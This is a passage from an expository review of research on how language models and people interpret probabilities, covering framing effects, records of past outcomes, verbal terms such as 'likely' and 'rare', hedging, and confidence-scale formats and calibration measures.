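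About two thirds of the original gap therefore remained, even though everyone in the last two groups read the same description of the player. This is good evidence that inferences can cause a framing effect, but it doesn't show that they cause all of it in ordinary reading, because a guess presented as a fact is harder to ignore than a reader's own vague impression. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a weaker effect, as one would expect if they already knew what a typical player does.

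Ratings in the experiment were also higher overall in the groups that read both figures, and Leong and colleagues think the double description may be partly responsible. Canonicalization could likewise make advice consistent while biasing all of it in the same direction.

The objection may excuse the models to some extent. The benchmark describes a single option by a single percentage, and the evidence from people is strongest in cases like this. Someone who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may be hinting at doubts, or may have expected better odds. Changing the answer from "uncertain" to "no" could be a reasonable reply to that person.

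The evidence is weaker for choices between gambles. The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. When the programmes are instead described by deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second, most prefer the gamble. *Framing Effects* leaves open whether speakers' habits can justify this reversal.

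Two of the benchmark's results also fit the objection poorly. If a wording carries a certain amount of information, capable readers should respond to it by roughly similar amounts, but the models' rates of change ran from 22% to 63%. And most of the effect remained after the instruction to disregard phrasing, which is odd if the models were drawing a considered inference. (People's inferences are often unconscious too, so this second point is only suggestive.)

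Leong and colleagues' design would give a better answer. A researcher could show a model each wording and ask what success rate is typical for such investments, or state the typical rate in the prompt and see whether the gap shrinks. Until someone does this, it seems fair to call the changes inconsistent without calling each one an error.

### How much 15 wins in 20 tells a reader

A more basic difference between a record of outcomes and a stated probability is that the record leaves the true rate uncertain. A reader who began by treating every success rate as equally plausible would have a best estimate of 73% for the surgeon with 15 successes in 20 operations, as worked out earlier. But for that reader there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 53% and 89%, and about a 10% chance that it is below 60%. A reader who has good reason to believe a stated 75% does not have this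 uncertainty.

The difference shows up when more evidence arrives. Suppose the surgeon's next five operations all fail. The reader of the record now has 15 successes in 25, and the estimate becomes

(15 + 1) / (25 + 2) = 59%

Someone who knows that the rate is 75% should attribute the five failures to bad luck and keep their estimate at 75%. In this sense, 15 out of 20 is weaker evidence than a stated 75%, even though the proportions are the same.

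The gap matters less for a single decision made today. A patient choosing whether to have the operation needs only the overall chance of success, which is 73% for one reader and 75% for the other. A stated figure also deserves extra weight only if its source knows more than the record shows, and a leaflet's "75%" may well come from the same 20 operations.

### Odds that people read and odds that they learn

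People often treat risks they read about differently from risks they know from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, contrasts reading a drug leaflet, which describes the risks, with deciding whether to back up a hard drive, where most people have only their own past to go on. Researchers call the resulting difference in choices the description–experience gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, describes the gap as systematic.

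The gap mainly concerns rare events. According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), people give rare events too much weight when they read about them, but act as if they gave them too little when they learn from experience. For example, reading about a 1-in-1,000 side effect may put someone off a drug, while a person whose hard drive has never failed may not bother with backups.

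Part of the explanation is statistical. A person who tries a gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Someone who has never seen the outcome can't be expected to allow for it properly, so there may be no error of judgment. Fox and Hadar proposed this explanation in 2006, but Barron and Ursino argue that it doesn't account for the whole effect.

In an experiment reported in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people chose between two options 100 times and saw the outcomes of both after every round. One task offered a certain 0 points or a gamble that won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time. The chance of never seeing the 10-point loss in 100 rounds is about 1 in 38,000.

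### Records given to language models

Ge and colleagues adapted this research to 20 language models and compared the models with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles, each in a winning and a losing version. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models did not play the gambles, so the researchers call the difference between the two formats a description–history gap.

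The researchers compared these choices with those of an ideal agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. Across all the questions, the choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. The correlations for the leading conversational models were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal.

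Every leading model chose less like the ideal agent when given records of past outcomes instead of stated odds. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like the ideal agent when they had records.

Some of the models' shift may have been sensible. One pair offered a 33% chance of winning 100 or a 34% chance of winning 96, worth 33 and 32.64 on average. In records of 20 plays, luck would put the second option ahead almost half the time, and a careful reader could then reasonably prefer it. But luck in the records affects both conversational and reasoning models, so it can't explain why conversational models shifted so much more. Many models also chose more rationally with 100 outcomes than with 20.

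The leading reasoning models showed a small gap, but nearly all the open models showed a large one, including those trained to reason. The shift was sharper in models with about 30 billion parameters than in those with 7 billion, although the larger models' choices stayed closer to the ideal agent's.

Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between conversational and reasoning models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from pairs of related open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical counterpart behaved like a reasoning model, and the same difference appeared in the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. In the Olmo-3 family, the later stages of training had no consistent effect, so the difference may arise in the first stage, when a model learns from worked examples. The paired models can differ in more than their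 mathematical training, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a controlled test.

Asking for mathematics in the prompt was a poor substitute for that training. Most models chose more rationally when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reduced the gain.

### Learning over many rounds

Horowitz and Plonsky also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, on their repeated-choice tasks. On average, the models, like people, chose as if they gave rare events too little weight. The ranges below cover two ways of giving the models the history of past rounds.

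| Gamble, against a certain 0 | Average payoff | People chose it | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% win 1, 10% lose 10 | −0.1 | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% |
| 90% lose 1, 10% win 10 | +0.1 | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% |

The order of the choices shows that the resemblance is superficial. After a rare loss, the models avoided the gamble in the next round, but the loss had almost no effect on their choices in the round after that. For people, the effect of a rare event was weakest three rounds later, and then they gradually became more wary, as if another were due. Across all tasks, the models picked whichever option had just paid more in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people.

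The models' choices also depended on how they received the history. In one version the earlier rounds were earlier messages in the conversation, and in the other each new prompt included a full list of them. One task had an option that paid 8 whenever the other paid 6, with both paying 0 the rest of the time, so the first option was never worse. Gemini chose it 96% of the time with the list and 67% without, and GPT-4o mini chose it 77% and 59% of the time. But the list did not help GPT-4o mini allow for rare losses. It took the losing gamble 90% of the time with the list and 82% without.

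If a record were summarised as counts, a model would not have to tally it. Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, tested GPT-4o mini with either the totals or the full list of results from 100 coin flips or draws of a ball from a bag, 70 of which had the same result. The model then predicted the next ten results. The best strategy is to predict the more common result all ten times. The model predicted that result 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls.

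Totals were not reliably better than lists overall, although the effect of the format differed between coins and balls. The model usually described a list before predicting, and often got it wrong. In one case it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones in a list of 100. It did no better overall when given the totals, which suggests that counting wasn't its only difficulty. Both studies used models that are weak by current standards, and a model that can run code could count the items in a list exactly.

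Showing a model a record of past outcomes can also reverse a preference it stated without one. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. All eight rated the experts higher. They then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked which to bet on. One had been right nine times and the other five.

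The expert had the better record in half the trials, so a good judge would have bet on each about equally often. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, betting on it as much as 70% of the time in one. The shortness of the records doesn't explain this, because for a reader with no prior opinion, a record of nine out of ten against five out of ten makes it about 97% likely that the first predictor is better. The models evidently gave weight to the label as well as the record, and the label shifted their bets towards the algorithm even though their stated trust favoured the expert.

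### Why reasoning models look steady in one test and not in another

Ge and colleagues found that gain and loss framing barely affected reasoning models. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their advice in about a third of cases. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference between these results, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Ge and colleagues used GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-5.

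Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at what "framing" means in each. Zhang and colleagues described the same prospect in two ways. Ge and colleagues turned wins into losses, so that an 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing 5,000. These are different gambles, and a consistent agent should switch its choice. When the alternative is a certain 3,500, the gamble is better for wins, with an average of 4,000 against 3,500, and worse for losses. Their measure was

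frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(choose A, wins) − (1 − P(choose A, losses))|

A model that calculates averages correctly scores 1. So does a person who plays safe with wins and gambles with losses, the classic human pattern, because that person also switches choices between the two. This may be why people looked surprisingly consistent in the study. A high score shows that a judge's choices for wins and losses mirror each other, but not that the choices would stay the same if the odds were reworded.

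The tasks also differ in whether a model can solve them by arithmetic. Ge and colleagues supplied every payoff, so a reasoning model could multiply each payoff by its probability and compare the results. The person thinking of investing in a friend's startup gives a probability but no payoffs, so even a model that reasons well has to fill in the rest from its general impression of the situation, which the wording can influence. Consistent with this, whether a model is a reasoning or a conversational one doesn't predict its results on the benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini, a conversational model, changed its advice slightly less often than GPT-5.

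The benchmark also let models answer "uncertain", and nearly all the changes involved that option, whereas Ge and colleagues made every model choose A or B. GPT-5 reversed between yes and no in 1.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2%, but these figures don't show how often the models would have reversed under a forced choice, because each "uncertain" answer would then have had to be a yes or a no.

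*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) offers some support for the idea that the task matters. Payne gave five models, including the reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on, stories in which every option had the same average payoff. In a story about a championship game, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. The reasoning models were affected about as much as the others. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same kind of choice as bare mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

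The sports story exaggerates the effect because its two versions describe different situations. The game is tied in one version, but in the other the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so the coach has good reason to gamble. In a story about changing careers, models showed the opposite pattern and made safer choices in the loss version. Payne's results are therefore better evidence that reasoning models respond to the story around the numbers than that they respond to wording alone.

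A cleaner test would take the benchmark's decisions, add payoffs to half of them, and offer "uncertain" as an answer for half of each group. If reasoning models were steady only with payoffs, the missing payoffs would be the main cause. If removing "uncertain" had the larger effect, much of the apparent conflict would come from the answer format.

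## Words such as "likely" and "rare"

Readers can count the outcomes in a record of past events, but when they see a word such as "likely" they have to guess what number the writer had in mind. Writers often use such words, partly because many people find them more natural than numbers and partly because a vague word fits when the writer's knowledge is vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, warn of an illusion of communication, in which people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do.

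### Measuring what a word means

Researchers usually show people a word, alone or in a sentence, and ask what probability it stands for. The average answer gives the word's typical meaning, and the spread of answers shows how much readers disagree. They can also give people a number and ask for a word. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much a probability changes when one person writes it as a word and another reads it.

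The literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each reader interprets these words fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ widely between readers. "Likely" might always mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are severe.

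The average probability people assign to a word can hide disagreement about what it means. In 1990, Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes few of them.

Several organisations have tried to solve the problem by fixing a range for each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%, with matching terms for low probabilities. But the scales differ. NATO's "likely" covers 60–90%, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities* define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, while the IPCC uses it for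 probabilities below 10%. A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" under the US guidelines but "unlikely" on the IPCC scale.

### How models read the words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares Mosteller and Youtz's human averages with answers from 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave ten numbers for each of the eleven words. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, they tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

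Pairs of opposites give a rough measure of this inflation. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models were roughly 5 points higher per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference was less than 1.5 points per word. The inflation was 2.1 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference was borderline significant, and not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

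Asking for explanations made most models' answers steadier but did not reliably bring them closer to people's answers. It also caused some strange errors. For example, GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text, including its quotation marks, would appear in ordinary writing.

The discrepancies are larger for medical words, for which the European Commission has its own definitions. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put simulated patient questions about ten terms to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the chatbots could answer freely, ChatGPT gave no number in 93.5% of its answers and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording and more serious conditions made the chatbots less likely to give a number. Jackson and colleagues then required one, and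 the table compares the answers for six of the terms with averages from an earlier meta-analysis of studies on people.

| Term | Official definition | People | Chatbots' average | Range across chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8–80.0% |
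| Possible | None | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Likely | None | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' figures were closer to ordinary readers' than to the official definitions. This is only partly right for "common", since Grok's 24.5% and Claude's 16.5% are closer to the official limit of 10% than to the human average. For "rare", ratios are more informative than differences, and the chatbots' 4.2% is less than half the human figure but 42 times the top of the official range.

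These chatbots gave lower numbers than people for eight of the ten terms, the opposite of the pattern in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. The two studies used different prompts, mostly different models and different human averages, and only one had a medical setting. In 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, the chatbot's number also changed significantly with the seriousness of the condition or the anxiety in the question. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for model inflation would therefore be unwise.

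### How models choose words for numbers

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the other direction, from numbers to words. They simulated a forecasting program that produces 100 slightly different estimates of a risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked nine models to describe the result. Each model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven terms for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The forecasts combined ten levels of likelihood with ten levels of certainty, in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights.

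Consistency was the share of repeated answers that matched when compared in pairs. The other measure, which the researchers call calibration, tests whether a model's words rise in step with the numbers. This is different from the usual meaning of calibration, so "order score" is a clearer name:

order score = share of pairs in the right order × log(number of terms used) / log(7)

A pair consists of two forecasts that the model described with different terms. The pair is in the right order if the forecast with the stronger term also has the higher value, and a tie counts as half. The last part of the formula penalises a narrow vocabulary, so a model that used only three terms, in perfect order, would score 0.56.

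These are the scores of five of the nine models:

| Model | Likelihood: order | Likelihood: consistency | Certainty: order | Certainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Consistency alone isn't enough. DeepSeek-R1-7B nearly always chose the same word for a given forecast, but its choices hardly followed the probabilities. GPT-5.4 did almost perfectly on likelihood, and its words were close to the ranges that experts recommend. Its average error was 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 for most of the others. Since most of the nine models were small, the study's title is too negative about the best current models, at least for likelihood.

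Putting the central probability and the amount of evidence directly in the prompt did not improve any model's scores. The models therefore seem to have difficulty choosing the word, not summarising the 100 estimates. The context sometimes affected the choice, but no context made all the models better or worse.

No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, but the low scores may be partly due to the task. For a risk near 50%, most estimates fell within about 14 points of the centre in even the least certain forecasts, and within about 3 in the most certain. The prompt did not specify how wide a spread counts as "completely uncertain", and a careful person might call all of these forecasts "somewhat certain". When the researchers scored the models against the actual spread of the forecast instead of the amount of evidence behind it, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

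*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested both directions in a round trip. Each model turned a random number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models did worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. Some error is unavoidable because each model uses a limited number of words. With k different values to choose from, the smallest possible average error is 25/k, or 1.7 points for the 15 values that GPT-5.5 used. The best models can recover their own numbers fairly well, but a person reading the same words may not.

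### Hedges about a model's own answers

Models also use these words about their own answers, as in "it is very likely that the answer is B". Researchers can then measure calibration in the usual sense by checking how often answers with a given word are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. The value was 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.677 for "almost certain", while people put these phrases at 0.853 and 0.92.

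The exact values are not very reliable. "Likely" received a value of zero, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received 0.355. This suggests that the data had too few examples of these phrases to fit them properly, and Duan and colleagues warn that values for rare phrases are unstable. The evidence for the general mismatch is better. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges predicted correctness worse than chance when the researchers used the values people assign to those phrases, and somewhat better than chance when they used values fitted to the model.

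A reader who sees only the text can also miss uncertainty that shows up in a model's internal probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would put more confidence in the right one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right one 75–78% of the time.

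In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest had about nine. This could matter for worried patients, because the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested wrote answers 69% longer when the question sounded anxious.

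Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted.

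### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges change what people do. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. They were split into four groups, three of which also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

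| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

The group without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is how often people would reach the same answer independently.

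Only the first-person group differed significantly from the no-hedge group in agreement and accuracy. This only weakly supports first-person wording over impersonal wording, because the two hedge groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system. The impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged answers. In the first-person group, the difference was smaller (73.4% and 79.5%) and not significant. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

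The hedges were placed at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. They probably still helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made almost any reason to check worthwhile. With a more accurate system, they might reduce people's accuracy. Impersonal hedges raised it by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, random impersonal hedges would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 74%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an accurate system should hedge selectively.

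### From a number to a word and back

Suppose that 5% of patients who take a drug get headaches. A chatbot summarises the evidence, follows the European Commission's definitions and describes headaches as a "common" side effect. A patient who reads the word as people do on average would then expect a risk of 58.7%:

5% → "common" → 58.7%

The reader would expect 587 of 1,000 patients to get headaches, instead of 50. Asking a chatbot what "common" means might not help much, because the four chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' study gave averages between 16.5% and 65.5%. The example combines results from separate studies, and individual readers will differ from the average. The summary is correct by the official definition, so checking it against that definition would not reveal the problem.

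The loss is smaller for high probabilities. On the IPCC scale, a 95% chance is "very likely", which people in the medical meta-analysis took to mean 84.3% on average. The phrase still roughly triples the apparent chance that the event won't happen, from 5% to about 16%.

A summary may also leave out the hedge. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often replaced qualified claims with general ones, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". In the paper's own study, 432 people and two chatbots rated how broadly research conclusions seemed to apply. Across both groups, conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than the same conclusions without a hedge. Software that turns text into charts has a similar problem. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026)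 gives the example of "nearly 70,000 square meters" becoming a bar at exactly 70,000.

### Printing a number beside the word

Publishing a table of definitions helps only a little. Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and give the range of probabilities they thought the authors meant. Across the four main terms, only 6.1% of the ranges were entirely within the official ones. Among people who could open the IPCC's table at any time, the figure was 13.5%. The test was strict, because a range with one end outside the official limits counted as only partly consistent. Still, few readers benefited from the table, and Wintle and colleagues note that people often ignore such guidelines.

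Two other groups saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence, and this worked better than the word alone. A later study in 24 countries found the same. Fordham University's summary of that study reports that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC uses it for probabilities above 90%. Adding numbers doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the guidelines intend. But only a small minority had interpreted "very likely" correctly without numbers, so many readers may still have misunderstood it with them.

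The precision of the number also matters. Printing "common (1–10%)" would correct the patient's estimate of 58.7%, but only a more specific figure, such as "common (about 5%)", would distinguish a 2% risk from a 9% one. For the same reason, Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors print a narrower range than the standard one when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". A developer whose system already has the probability can copy it directly into the text, so that the reader doesn't have to rely on the model's choice of word.

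Another approach is to train models to choose better words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to a model's confidence using the average meaning people give each hedge. This could correct a model that uses "likely" differently from most people, but no word will suit both a reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and one who takes it to mean at least 75%. Printing a number, as in "likely (70%)", avoids that disagreement, but if the number is only the model's guess about its own accuracy, it makes the guess look more precise without making it more reliable.

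## Answer formats: confidence scales, forced choices and lists

The designer of a system that prints "likely (70%)" has to choose how the model gives its estimate. They might ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, a score out of 20, one of four lettered options or a list of five estimates, and the same model can judge the same case differently depending on the format.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

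The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to prompt it for a number, called its verbalized confidence. Researchers use this method widely because it works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence using token probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "B" a probability of 0.72 just before answering a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to that figure can treat 72% as its confidence in B. This is harder with longer answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and the probability is divided among them.

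A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 answers are B, the confidence in B is 80%. This takes 20 times as much computation as asking once, and a model that keeps making the same mistake will look very confident.

The three methods can give different figures for the same question. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research, which generally found verbalized confidence more accurate than token probabilities, but still overconfident and limited to a few common values.

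Wang and colleagues trained models to give finer estimates by combining the two. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into equal bins, gave each bin its own token, and averaged over the tokens the model might write:

estimate = sum over bins of (value of the bin × probability of its token)

If a model assigns 60% probability to a bin centred on 75% and 40% to a bin centred on 85%, the estimate is the weighted average, 79%. The best model using this method outperformed earlier methods on several tasks. But the method needs extra training and access to token probabilities, so it can't replace a written score everywhere.

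### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how much of the usual confidence scale six models used. The models answered 3,136 questions from three datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

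| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Correct when it gave that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |

Gemini was right 78% of the time overall and 79% of the time when it gave a confidence rating of 100 (absolute certainty), so that rating was almost useless for identifying correct answers.

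Part of the cause seems to be a preference for certain numbers. In the two models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability among the leading options for the rating. Changing the range didn't remove this preference. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models' ratings stayed close to the top instead of spreading out. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of their ratings were clearly outside the range.

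Rounding alone is fairly harmless, though. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves a rating by at most 2.5 points, while the gaps between rating and accuracy in the table range from 10 to 29 points. The models were also overconfident, and a finer scale wouldn't fix that.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration with a single figure, the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

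expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 47 of them right, which is 94%. It states 100% confidence in another 50 and gets 48 right, which is 96%. Both gaps are four percentage points, so the calibration error is four points.

But with ten bins of equal width, 90% is exactly on the border between two bins. If the software puts those answers in the top bin with the others, that bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the error is zero even though the model's answers haven't changed.

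When ratings cluster, moving the border between two bins can shift half of the answers, rather than the few it would shift if the ratings were spread evenly. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error was 8.2 points with ten bins of equal width, 10.2 points with twenty, and 5.1 points with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Two models' calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same bins and show how the ratings were distributed.

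A low calibration error also doesn't make the ratings useful. A model that is right 78% of the time and always states 78% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its ratings don't help anyone find its mistakes.

### Whether a 0–20 scale works better

To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Dai and Wang rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted those above a threshold, either 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence. They then calculated

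meta-d′ = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. If the two shares are equal, it is zero. Dividing by a related quantity, d′, gives an efficiency ratio meant to show how much of the available information the ratings capture.

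This ratio was higher on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. The gains were modest, between 0.03 and 0.08. For example, GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model, so fewer options were not always better.

The standard version of meta-d′, which the psychologists Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, was designed for tasks with two kinds of stimulus, such as dots that drift left or right. In these tasks, d′ measures how well a person tells the two apart, and researchers calculate it from the person's choices alone. They then fit a statistical model to all of the person's confidence ratings to find meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence ratings reflect all the information behind their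 choices.

Dai and Wang use one threshold at a time instead of fitting all the ratings, and their formulas derive both quantities in their ratio from the confidence scores. The ratio can still describe how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, but a value of 0.95 doesn't mean what it would in a study of people.

The ratings that pass the threshold also differ by scale. A rating above 0.9 means 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 10 on the 0–10 scale. A model that habitually answers 90 out of 100 therefore falls just short of passing. This could explain some of the apparent advantage of the 0–20 scale.

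The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Gemini, the paper reports a 0.79 chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. But its other figures imply that Gemini gave 100 to well over half of its wrong answers, so a right answer could at best tie with those. Even if every other wrong answer was rated below every right one, the value could not be much above 0.6. The clustering is obvious from simple counts, but the benefit of a 0–20 scale needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

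### One estimate or a list

Extreme ratings can also hide how a model responds to new evidence. A model that starts at 100% can't go higher, so its answers can't show whether it took supporting evidence into account. Asking for several estimates instead of one might help. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this in October 2026, along with a change in how the new evidence was worded.

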